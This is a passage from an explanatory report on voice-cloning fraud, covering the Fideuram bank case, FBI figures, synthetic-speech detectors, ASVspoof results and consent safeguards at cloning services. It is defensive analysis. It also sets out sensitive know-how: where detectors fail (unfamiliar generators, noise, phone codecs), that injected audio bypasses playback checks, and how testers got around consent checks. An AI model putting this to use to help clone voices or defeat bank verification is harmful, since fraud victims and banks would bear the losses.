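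In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not enable listeners to tell real voices from artificial ones either, although their brain responses to the two differed afterwards. The paper presents this as a reason to develop better training. Until better training exists, employers have little reason to rely on staff who have taken a short course to detect cloned voices.

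### A familiar voice from a familiar number

In all these experiments, people sat at a computer and listened to strangers, but fraud often depends on a voice the victim knows well. A relative might notice that an accent is missing when a stranger would not, but also has more reason to act quickly.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which the German research centre CISPA lists among its publications, tested this situation with real telephone calls to seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice. A false caller ID made the call appear to come from the relative's or friend's number.

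The study found the combination "highly persuasive" in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants thought it would work especially well in a supposed family emergency, such as a car accident or an arrest. They saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance, which a fraudster could not easily guess.

The researchers analysed the participants' accounts for common themes, a method that can help explain why people comply but not measure how often they do. Even if all seven recipients had obeyed, a 95% confidence interval for the wider rate would run from about 59% to 100%. The calls also combined a fake voice with a known name on the screen, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the voice. The name may have convinced recipients of the caller's identity before the caller spoke.

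### The Fideuram transfers

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian bank Fideuram, ordered transfers of about €95 million to foreign accounts at the request of people impersonating his business contacts. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* revealed the fraud on 25 September. Other outlets then emphasised different parts of it. The title of Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) refers only to messages, whereas il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) attributes the fraud to "the cloned voice that deceived Fideuram". Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) mentions both.

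The fraud did use both, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows *Corriere*'s reconstruction. It began with a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers so that the group would not miss a deal abroad, and said technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly.

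A man then telephoned Molesini, introduced himself as Paolo Nastasi, head of the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman, and offered to act as intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised his voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the names of the companies and the account details. On Molesini's instructions, Fideuram's finance director sent the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

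The written messages made the request and told the bank where to pay, and the call served to confirm them. The request supposedly came from the chief executive, but the cloned voice was the lawyer's. Nobody can know whether Molesini would have paid without the call. The amount was not absurd for a bank that manages about €450 billion, and Italian companies had lost large sums to fraudsters before. Il Giornale cites losses of €5.5 million at the gaming company Sisal and €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and regards the cloned voice as the advance on the methods used in those cases.

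The fraudsters did not break into any computer system, and none of these accounts mentions an automatic voice check. Such a check would probably have made no difference at the last step, because the finance director was acting on a real order from the chairman. A verifier would have correctly accepted Molesini's voice. Molesini had been deceived earlier, in a conversation where his memory of a voice was the only voice check. A call back to Nastasi on a known number might have exposed the fraud.

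The bank's internal controls raised the alarm, and a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million. In May a Milan judge ordered the seizure of another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that €59 million was recovered in total. The other €36 million is missing, and the thieves have reportedly converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors have named one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, and are looking for the rest of the group. They are not investigating Molesini, who resigned in March for what the official statement called personal reasons. Nastasi had no part in the affair.

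Neither Il Post nor il Giornale explains how investigators established that the voice was synthetic. Molesini recognized the voice, so the imitation was good, but a talented human mimic might have managed that too. The press reports that the voice was cloned, which is plausible because recordings of a prominent lawyer's interviews and conference speeches are easy to find.

### Other people deceived

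Il Giornale reports that Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds involving cloned voices and have so far found no link between the three cases. In a 2024 Hong Kong case, an employee doubted a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a fake finance chief confirmed the request. As at Fideuram, the fraudsters used a voice to make something in writing more believable.

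| Case | Who or what the clone deceived | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2024 | An employee | $25 million lost |
| Fideuram, February 2026 | The chairman | €95 million sent, €36 million still missing |
| Second Italian bank, May 2026 | A manager | About €24 million sent, part recovered |
| Third, smaller Italian bank | Staff; no automatic check reported | About €2 million, part recovered |
| Journalists' tests, from 2023 | Automatic checks; in one test, the reporter's family as well | None stolen |

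People also use cloned voices to deceive for reasons other than money. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the political consultant behind the call paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The consultant was later fined $6 million.

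In the table, only Joanna Stern's test on her bank and her family belongs under "both". A real theft could involve deceiving both an automatic check and a person within one call. For example, Centrelink's officers can see that a caller has used a voiceprint, so they might be less suspicious of a clone that had passed the automatic check.

### What the FBI counts

News stories often measure AI fraud in the United States using the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises what the public reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893,346,472 in losses for 2025, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

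Both numbers include more than voice cloning, because the FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label covers chatbot-written emails, fake profiles and false celebrity videos as well as cloned voices. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a complaint about a fraudulent fund that merely promised to invest in AI.

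Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Voice cloning probably plays a larger part in some of the smaller categories. The FBI mentions it in connection with business email compromise, in which fraudsters trick companies into sending payments. AI-related losses from this type of fraud were about $30 million across 135 complaints, roughly 1% of all business email compromise losses. The FBI also reports losses of over $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, but it does not make clear whether all of those calls involved a clone.

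The FBI's table of AI-related complaints is also incomplete. Its categories add up to 13,496 complaints, leaving 8,868 without a published crime type. The losses in the matching table add up to about $799 million, about $95 million less than the total. The figures do not show a trend, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, according to a note in its comparison for people over 60.

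The true scale could be higher or lower. Victims who never suspect a clone do not mention AI, and many fraud victims never report the crime. Others may blame AI for an ordinary human impostor. The FBI says that total investment losses of more than $8 billion demonstrate that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. They do not demonstrate this, because the gap between total losses and those attributed to AI would look the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI.

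### Thefts through automatic checks

None of the Italian or Hong Kong thefts was a confirmed case of a clone passing an automatic voiceprint check, and the FBI has no category for such thefts. These records do not prove that no such theft has happened. The tests by journalists and by Wang and colleagues do not show how often criminals have stolen money this way.

Banks have little reason to publicise such a theft, and publicity might invite more attempts. Seven months passed before the public learned of the Fideuram fraud, even though the bank had filed a criminal complaint and its chairman had resigned. The report on the two other Italian cases does not name the banks. A bank that quietly refunds one customer after a telephone theft may never involve prosecutors.

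The bank may not know what happened either, because an accepted clone looks much like the customer in a verifier's log. The theft comes to light only if the customer disputes a payment, and even then someone has to examine the audio, if the bank kept it. Without that evidence, investigators might attribute the loss to a stolen phone or leaked personal details, which the thief may well have used too. They could also make the opposite mistake and blame cloning for a relative's imitation, like the one that fooled HSBC's system in 2017.

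Another explanation may be that these thefts are rare because criminals have easier methods. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and links this crime to fraudsters who pose as a bank's support staff. They can persuade customers to hand over their login details without a recording of the customer's voice or software to imitate it. Banks could help settle this by publishing how many disputed payments followed an accepted voice check, and how many of those calls contained synthetic speech when the audio was examined.

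## Detecting synthetic speech during a call

A synthetic-speech detector can classify a voice as human or machine-generated during a call, before any money is transferred. The best detectors make few mistakes on speech from the generators they were trained on, but they do much worse on speech from other generators. Because nearly all callers are genuine, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low.

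### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train a detector on recordings labelled as real or synthetic. The detector's neural network gives each clip a score, and training adjusts the network until real speech tends to score higher. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set prepared for a public detection contest, with 18,797 real clips and 163,560 synthetic ones. A network could be right about 90% of the time on this set by labelling every clip synthetic, so developers usually give mistakes on real clips more weight. The operator then sets a threshold score, as with a verifier. At any threshold, the detector will flag some genuine callers and miss some clones.

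Nobody tells the network which cues to use, so it may learn to rely on a faint buzz from the vocoder, sudden jumps in phase, or slightly misplaced resonances of the vocal tract. It may also rely on quirks in how the data was collected, which improves contest results but is probably useless on a telephone line. In older collections, for example, detectors could exploit the stretches without speech. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore tests on versions of two older collections with those stretches removed, on which detectors perform worse. For ASVspoof 5, Wang, Delgado and colleagues trimmed the silence from the beginning and end of their test clips.

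### From hand-made features to pretrained models

Hong and colleagues, whose cloned voices often passed a strict verifier, also trained five detectors on the same recordings. The results follow the history of the field quite closely.

| Detector | What it works on | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFCC + GMM | Spectral features chosen by engineers | 12.43% |
| ResNet34 | Spectrogram, treated as an image | 3.21% |
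| RawNet2 | Waveform | 2.14% |
| AASIST | Waveform | 1.37% |
| XLS-R + AASIST | Waveform, through a pretrained speech model | 0.83% |

Linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) are a few numbers that summarize the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands for each slice of sound. Two statistical models, one fitted to real speech and one to synthetic speech, each estimate how likely those numbers are, and the score is the ratio of the two estimates. Evenly spaced bands keep more high-frequency detail than bands modelled on human hearing do, but the method can use only the kind of detail that engineers chose to measure.

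RawNet2 takes the raw waveform as input, so four seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second becomes 64,000 numbers. A bank of 20 filters splits the sound into frequency bands, and later layers find patterns in them and combine the results over time. AASIST adds a graph whose nodes represent frequency regions and stretches of time. The network learns how strongly each node should influence the others, so an oddity in one frequency region can count for more when it coincides with one at a particular moment.

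XLS-R is a self-supervised model, meaning that it learned from unlabeled recordings by working out hidden parts from the sound around them. It was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, so its internal features already capture a good deal about how speech normally sounds. AASIST uses those features in place of its own early layers. Hong and colleagues' version needs about three seconds of computing for each minute of audio, which is fast enough for a live call.

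### The ASVspoof contests

Most published detectors were trained or tested on data from the ASVspoof contests. The first contest, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the 2019 contest was the first to include fakes from neural networks such as WaveNet. According to *Spooftral* (2026), the 2019 training data contained six attacks, and 11 of the 13 attacks in the final test were new. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) gave teams no matching training data, on the grounds that nobody can predict what a real attacker will use.

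The ASVspoof 5 contest used recordings of almost 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier contests relied on about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. Its final test had 138,688 real and 542,086 synthetic clips, with 16 kinds of attack that did not appear in the training data. The people who made the synthetic clips could test them on stand-in detectors and improve them. Seven of the 16 attacks also included small alterations designed to mislead the detector, the verifier or both.

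Designs that had done well before did much worse on this test. AASIST had an equal error rate of 29.12%, compared with 1.37% in Hong and colleagues' test, and RawNet2 had one of 36.04%, compared with 2.14%. The best entry limited to the supplied data reached 8.61%, and the best entry allowed to use pretrained speech models reached 2.59%. Both combined several networks, which a call centre might find expensive to run on every call.

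The organisers also stopped ranking detectors by equal error rate, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance and the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. They now use a weighted cost:

$$\text{cost}=\beta R+A,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=1.9$$

$R$ is the share of real clips the detector rejects, and $A$ is the share of synthetic clips it accepts. The organisers assumed that accepting a synthetic clip does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real one, but that real clips are 19 times as common as synthetic ones. $R$ therefore has nearly twice the weight of $A$.

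Entries were ranked at the threshold that suited each one best, which no operator could know beforehand. At a threshold fixed in advance, about −0.64, the winning entry in the open category would have accepted every fake, because all its scores lay between 0 and 1. A simple rescaling can correct this, but the result shows that a low published error rate doesn't assure a buyer that the product's threshold is right.

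Newer contests focus on messier audio. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a test of more than 100,000 clips, altered in ways that resemble ordinary media handling. The organisers told teams there were four languages but not which regional dialects to expect. WildSpoof, also from 2026, covers speech recorded outside studios. One team's account of its entry, *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), reports notably worse results on the final test than on an earlier one, possibly because of unfamiliar conditions.

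### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues got their 0.83% in a test with new voices, but all three cloning programs in the test had also contributed to the training data. They used 30 of their 50 speakers for training, ten for adjustments and ten for the test.

To test detection on other generators, the researchers collected 157 real clips and 169 synthetic ones. The synthetic clips came from eight newer systems, most of which the public could not download. The equal error rate rose to 24.84%, about 30 times the original figure. That means mistakes on roughly 39 real clips and 42 synthetic ones.

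The sample includes only 157 real clips, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 18% to 32%. Developers tend to publish their best samples, so speech from demonstrations may be harder to detect than what a fraudster would typically produce. One of the eight systems is a strange choice because its purpose is to give audio a sense of space. These problems would not account for a thirtyfold increase, but 24.84% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for cloned speech in general.

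The same detector did much better on English recordings from ASVspoof 2021, with error rates of 3.48% and 4.59%, even though its labelled training data was in Mandarin. Those recordings include speech from older generators that were also new to the detector, so an unfamiliar generator is not always a problem. Hong and colleagues found that many of the failures involved diffusion models that produced natural rhythm, breathing and consistent phase. Much of the training speech had come through vocoders with characteristic faults that the newer systems did not share.

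Detectors keep failing on new generators because training rewards any cue that separates the training examples. If a vocoder's buzz is enough, training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything subtler, and a generator without the buzz may pass as human. Developers can add the new generator to the training data, but Hong and colleagues point out that new designs appear monthly while retraining can take months or years. The detectors tested in *From One Stolen Utterance* had the same problem, with error rates of 16% and 46% on clones.

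Results from ASVspoof 5 suggest that broader training helps. The generators in its final test were also new to the detectors, yet the best entry had an error rate of 2.59%. The task was easier in one respect, because all the real speech came from the same audiobook project as the training data. A bank's calls differ from any public collection in their speakers, equipment, subject matter and generators.

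Noise is a more manageable problem than unfamiliar generators, because developers can simulate traffic or a bad connection in advance but not a generator that doesn't exist yet. When Hong and colleagues added background noise with a tenth of the power of the speech, the detector's error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. They then trained the detector with RawBoost, a method that adds noise and distortion to the training recordings, and the error rate fell to 2.55% on noisy speech and 0.53% on clean speech. They don't report results for noisy speech from unfamiliar generators, the combination that should concern banks most.

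### Putting a limit on the error

An error rate describes how a detector did on one set of clips. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, tried to calculate an upper limit on how often a detector would fail under a given kind of change, such as added noise. Let $Z$ be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer after a random change to the clip. The detector is wrong when $Z$ falls below one half, and a standard inequality limits how often that can happen:

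$$P\left(Z<\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\right]\quad\text{for any } t<0$$

The expression in brackets is always positive and exceeds 1 whenever the detector is wrong, so its average is at least the share of errors. Suppose $t$ is −10 and four altered versions of a clip give $Z$ values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is about 0.11, which suggests an upper limit of 11% on the error rate, even though the detector got all four right. Four versions are far too few for a guarantee. Kushnir and colleagues used thousands, divided them into batches, took the largest batch average and added a safety margin.

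They applied the method to 300 clips that their detector had classified correctly. When they removed all sound above 2.5 to 3 kilohertz, they could guarantee an error rate below 1% for 99% of the clips. With moderate background noise they could do so for fewer than 40%, and with room echo for fewer than 9%. The calculated limits on the share of fakes missed ranged from 14% to 52% for speech from six generators. Further training on a tenth of each generator's samples lowered the limits to between 6% and 27%.

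A limit of 52% is a weak guarantee. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether such a limit reflects a weak detector or an overcautious calculation. The method also needs many samples from a generator before it can produce a result for that generator. It could help a bank compare products before buying one, but it can't cover a cloning program that the tester doesn't have.

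### What the telephone removes

Laboratory detectors usually receive audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can represent frequencies up to 8 kilohertz. Traditional telephone audio is sampled 8,000 times a second and stops at 4 kilohertz or a little below. It therefore lacks the upper half of that range, including much of the hiss in "s" and "f" and any faults that a vocoder left there.

Compression then alters what remains. A mobile codec such as AMR encodes speech using a simplified model of the voice, then rebuilds the sound at the other end. In the narrowband setting that ASVspoof 5 used, AMR transmits between 4.75 and 12.2 kilobits a second, compared with 128 for uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same sampling rate. This process can remove fine detail that might have exposed a clone, and it adds artificial traces to genuine speech. Compression can therefore make a detector more likely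 both to miss clones and to flag real people.

Hong and colleagues tested their detector on audio compressed as MP3 and OGG files, and its error rate stayed below 1%. They suggest that it would therefore cope with phone banking, but the two MP3 settings used 100 and 245 kilobits a second, many times what a mobile call uses, so the experiment is good evidence about podcasts but weak evidence about phone calls. They also credit RawBoost for the stable error rate, although the 0.83% they report for unaltered audio comes from the detector trained without it.

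ASVspoof 5 is closer to the conditions of a call. The organisers reduced part of the test audio to telephone bandwidth, passed it through three speech codecs, and simulated a call from a mobile device over the public network. In their fuller evaluation, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that performance suffered when they applied neural codecs. This is understandable, because models such as VALL-E produce sound with the same kind of codec, so real speech that has passed through one is, in a sense, partly synthetic.

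The loss of high frequencies may matter less than noise, echo and compression. Kushnir and colleagues included similar filtering in their detector's training, and the detector withstood it very well. Noise, echo and compression do more than remove part of the signal, and they vary from call to call. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026), an article in the American Bankers Association's journal, states that many real-time detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone audio but gives no figures, so a bank would have to measure the loss on its own calls.

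### Combining the detector with the verifier

A detector alone cannot authenticate a caller, since a stranger speaking naturally would pass. Spoofing-aware verification combines the detector with a speaker verifier to accept only real speech from the right person. The simplest method requires callers to pass both tests, but it refuses more genuine customers. If each test wrongly refuses 2% of them and the errors are independent, about 4% fail. Many systems therefore merge the two scores into one, so that a strong result on one test can make up for a middling result on the other.

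ASVspoof 5 measures such systems with a cost that covers all three outcomes a service wants to avoid:

$$\text{cost}=1.58\,R+0.16\,A_{\text{stranger}}+0.84\,A_{\text{clone}}$$

$R$ is the share of genuine customers refused, and the other two terms are the shares of strangers and clones accepted. A system that accepted everyone would have a cost of 1. The organisers' verifier had a cost of 0.69 without any detector, and adding AASIST, a weak detector, lowered it only to 0.68. The best entry that used outside data reached 0.08, and all the top entries combined separate verifiers and detectors.

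Merging everything into a single score hides the reason for a refusal. Tan and colleagues, who distinguish target, nontarget and spoof trials, built a network that compares the call with an enrolment recording and gives a separate score for each possibility. They then calculate how strongly the evidence favours the customer:

$$\frac{P(\mathbf{x}\mid\text{target})}{w\,P(\mathbf{x}\mid\text{spoof})+(1-w)\,P(\mathbf{x}\mid\text{nontarget})}$$

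The system uses the logarithm of this ratio. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the pair of recordings and $w$ is the share of impostors that the service expects to use synthetic speech. In an invented example, a call has likelihoods of 0.30 for the customer, 0.20 for a clone and 0.01 for a stranger. If the service expects 80% of impostors to use clones, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.162, or about 1.9. If it expects 10%, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.029, or about 10. The service can change $w$ as fraud patterns change, without retraining the network. It can also respond differently to a suspected clone and a suspected stranger.

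On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech with synthetic counterparts, the system's cost was 0.13, compared with 0.24 for a comparable older system. On ASVspoof 5, however, its cost was 0.60, slightly worse than the older system's 0.59, and using a pretrained speech model lowered it only to 0.45. Deliberately altered fakes caused much of the remaining confusion. Adjusting $w$ helped mainly when fakes were very rare. When fakes made up 0.5% of attempts, it reduced the cost from 0.92 to 0.86, which is still not much better than accepting everyone.

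Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, tested models that take recordings and written instructions and answer in words. Without special training, two such models correctly identified a voice as the customer, a stranger or a fake 28% and 44% of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. After training on 1.8 million pairs of recordings, the better one reached 89%, compared with 87% for the best conventional combination in the study. It also had a lower error score on a sample from ASVspoof 5, at 0.19 against 0.32.

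However, the conventional combination had a lower equal error rate, 13% against 22%. The language model outputs a word, and that word's probability is a poor score for setting a threshold. Language models also need far more computing power. They can generate an explanation of a refusal for a fraud investigator, but training them to give reasons lowered accuracy slightly in a comparison on equal data, from 86% to between 84% and 85%. Nobody has yet checked systematically whether the reasons are true.

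### How many alarms would be right?

The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how many callers are fraudulent. Suppose a bank receives 750,000 calls, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and every fraudulent caller uses synthetic speech. If the detector makes both kinds of mistake at the rate $e$, and $\pi$ is the share of calls with synthetic speech, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-e)}{\pi(1-e)+(1-\pi)e}$$

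The table applies this to Hong and colleagues' error rates for familiar generators, for noisy speech without extra training, and for unfamiliar generators.

| Error rate | Clones caught | Clones missed | Genuine callers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83% | 992 | 8 | 6,217 | 14% |
| 16.24% | 838 | 162 | 121,638 | 0.7% |
| 24.84% | 752 | 248 | 186,052 | 0.4% |

Even with the detector that catches 99% of clones, about six out of seven alarms are false, because there are 749 genuine calls for every clone. If the clones came from unfamiliar generators, the bank would wrongly flag a quarter of its customers and miss a quarter of the clones.

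Goldstein and Sattar are the source for the figure of one call in 750, which is roughly the share of banking calls they say "was flagged as potentially fraudulent". They do not say how many of those calls were fraudulent or involved a synthetic voice, and Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud detection. The true rate of cloned calls could be much lower. If only ten of the 750,000 calls used clones, about one in 630 alarms from the detector with the 0.83% error rate would be correct.

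A bank can set a stricter threshold than the equal-error point. If a hypothetical stricter setting flagged 0.1% of genuine callers and caught 90% of clones, 55% of alarms would be right. An alarm can also prompt an extra question or delay a large transfer instead of ending the call. Asking an extra question on 6,217 of 750,000 calls may be tolerable, though refusing that many customers probably would not be.

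An error rate measured on four-second clips can't be applied directly to a ten-minute conversation, because repeated testing creates more chances for a false alarm. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding fraud checks that continue during a call. If a system tested ten stretches of speech, each with an independent 0.83% chance of a false alarm, it would flag 8% of genuine callers. The true figure would be lower because errors within one call are likely to be related, and a well-designed system would combine the results before raising an alarm.

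### Playback and injected audio

Liveness detection checks whether the voice comes from a person speaking at that moment. One approach looks for signs of playback, such as the way a loudspeaker changes the sound and the echo a room adds, which the microphone records along with the voice. A detector can learn these traces, although ASVspoof 2021 found playback difficult to detect in real rooms, which vary widely.

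Playback detection works only against a presentation attack, where somebody plays fake speech to a microphone. In an injection attack, the audio enters the system digitally without passing through a loudspeaker or a room, so a test that detects every playback could still accept every injected clone. The verification part of ASVspoof 5 assumes this situation, with synthetic speech entering a telephone line directly.

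A synthetic-speech detector may not flag a genuine recording of the customer played during a call, because a human produced the speech. A service that wants to catch both synthetic speech and replayed recordings needs a detector for each, and each detector adds its own false alarms.

Another approach is to ask the caller to repeat unpredictable words, like the bank app's random digits. This stops old recordings but not speech generators. Voice conversion is a more basic problem because a live person is speaking and responding. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) conclude in *PITCH* that liveness checks are in principle ineffective against it. "Liveness detection" on a bank's website could refer to any of these tests, so customers can't tell from the phrase which attacks the bank's test covers.

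### Asking the caller to do something difficult

*PITCH* proposes a test in which the person answering asks the caller to say a sentence in an unusual way, such as whispering or cupping a hand over the mouth, in the hope that voice-conversion software will handle it badly. Unlike speaker verification, the test needs no enrolment recording. The sentence changes each time, so the caller can't prepare the answer in advance.

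Mittal and colleagues recorded 100 people performing 20 such tasks and reading normally, 18,600 recordings in all. They converted these into other participants' voices to make about 1.6 million fakes. A program then calculated how badly each recording had suffered:

$$M=\frac{1}{3}\left[(1-C)+W+\left(1-\frac{Q}{5}\right)\right]$$

$C$ is 1 if the recording contains the requested task and 0 if it doesn't, $W$ measures how much of the sentence was lost, and $Q$ is an automatic quality rating out of 5. A genuine caller who complies, loses 10% of the sentence and gets a rating of 4.5 would score about 0.07. A fake that lacks the requested whisper, loses 40% of the sentence and gets a rating of 3 would score 0.6.

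For normal reading, a random fake scored worse than a random real recording 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This figure averaged 74.4% across all the tasks and 88.7% across the best ten. The researchers chose those ten for their results on the same recordings, so their average might be lower on new ones. Two existing detectors scored 75.1% and 86.0% in the study, so the advantage of the ten tasks over the better detector is fairly small.

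People benefited from the tasks as well. On a harder set of clips, half real and half fake, listeners were right 72.6% of the time, or 79.4% if they saw the program's verdict and could change their answers. Accuracy reached 84.5% when the program's verdict replaced theirs if it was more confident. The program alone was right 87.7% of the time, so adding listeners did not make the system more accurate. When listeners were right and the program was wrong, they switched to its answer 29.8% of the time. Mittal and colleagues still want a person to make most of the decisions, because an agent who wrongly ends a call cannot undo it.

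Each task takes about six seconds, so 750,000 calls would take up 1,250 hours of callers' time. Agents would also have to explain the task and deal with confused customers. If the bank challenged only the 7,209 callers flagged by the detector with the 0.83% error rate, the total would be about 12 hours. Challenging callers only after an alarm makes more sense than challenging everybody, though a clone that the detector missed would then face no challenge.

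Most participants said they were willing or very willing to do the ten tasks. But they were study volunteers, and a customer reporting a stolen card from a crowded train may be less willing to whisper to the bank. Reviewers judged that speakers performed the task properly in about 86% of genuine recordings, but in only 43% for one of the discarded tasks. Some real customers would therefore fail because they misunderstood the task or were too embarrassed to do it properly.

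The tasks may also stop working as cloning software improves. Six of nine challenges from an earlier study no longer worked against the newer conversion program that Mittal and colleagues used. They argue that some task will always defeat such software because it does not simulate the physics of speech. That seems too confident, since a model trained on enough recordings of whispering might learn to reproduce it. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial generators, or callers with lisps and other speech impairments, who might need different thresholds or another way to prove their identity.

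## Restricting cloning at the source

Verifiers and detectors examine speech after it reaches the bank. Other measures act earlier, on the cloning service, the model it uses, or the recordings from which the clone is made. These measures all depend on people over whom the bank has little control.

### Permission from the speaker

A cloning service can forbid users to copy a voice without permission, but the rule has little effect unless the service checks that they have it. In March 2025 the US organisation Consumer Reports compared products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

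NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box stating that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but Consumer Reports easily got around this. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, the only safeguard that NBC called even "somewhat effective". NBC counted five products with weak safeguards instead of four, presumably because it included Resemble AI. Four of the services were free, and ElevenLabs, the most expensive, charged $5.

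A tick-box confirming the speaker's consent stops only honest users. A recorded consent statement is harder to fake because the user must get the speaker to record it. The service can use speech recognition to check that the statement contains the required words, and speaker verification to check that the voice matches the one in the sample. Speaker verification has much the same weakness here as in a bank's voice check, because it measures how similar two voices are and a cloned voice could pass.

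Neither test establishes the speaker's name. Microsoft has speakers state their first and last names and the company that will use the voice. The recording documents who agreed to what, although someone still has to confirm that the name is real.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes that each user read aloud a newly generated consent statement. A language model writes one sentence that gives consent and names the cloning model, and another on an everyday topic to cover more speech sounds. Cloning starts only after speech recognition confirms that the speaker has read the right words, and the demonstration copies the voice from that same recording. Old recordings are therefore of little use, as with the random digits in the bank app. Hugging Face concedes that its gate is "not foolproof", because the statement could itself be synthetic. The protection therefore depends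 partly on whether other services allow cloning without consent.

### From a private preview to a product

Developers can also limit who can use a model. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI had given it only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. Partners could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored how partners used the model.

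OpenAI said that any wide release of voice cloning technology should include a check that the speaker had knowingly taken part and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. It also urged phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, whether or not it ever released Voice Engine widely. This advice moved some of the burden from OpenAI to the banks, but it was sound because restrictions on OpenAI's model don't stop people from using other models.

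OpenAI has since made cloning from a recording available to more customers. In its 2026 developer documentation, OpenAI offers the feature to "eligible customers", who must apply through its sales team. The speaker reads a fixed consent phrase and supplies a sample of up to a minute, and the system rejects the request if the two voices don't match. OpenAI called for a similar consent check in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced a conversational model with custom voices and telephone support, so an approved customer's software can now hold a phone conversation in a copy of a real person's voice.

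Other companies have changed less consistently. In its 2025 response to Consumer Reports, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. xAI's *Custom Voices* lets users in the United States, except in Illinois, clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. Its instructions do not mention a consent check, though xAI may still have one.

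In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify, alleging that the company relied on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox" for consent. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests in which testers opened an account with only an email address and cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech. Speechify now also shows users a script to read, but the federation calls this safeguard deceptive because it is so easy to evade. These are a campaign group's allegations, and no regulator has ruled on them.

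Company figures on unauthorised cloning would show more than lists of safeguards. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED (Joint Economic Committee, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, 2026). In her letter to ElevenLabs, she asked how many attempts at unauthorised cloning the company had detected, and how many it had caught only after generating the voice (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). ElevenLabs told the news site Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", while the other three companies did not immediately respond (Axios, *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026).

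### Lists of protected voices

A no-go list works for a few hundred celebrities but would not work for a bank's customers. The service has to compare each new voice with every voice on the list, and each comparison can produce a false match. If the false match rate is one in 10,000 and the list has 500 names, the share of innocent users whom the service would block is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{500}\approx 4.9\%$$

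This assumes the errors are independent. With Centrelink's three million voiceprints on the list, each new voice would match about 300 of them by chance. The agency would also have to share its customers' voiceprints or recordings with every cloning company.

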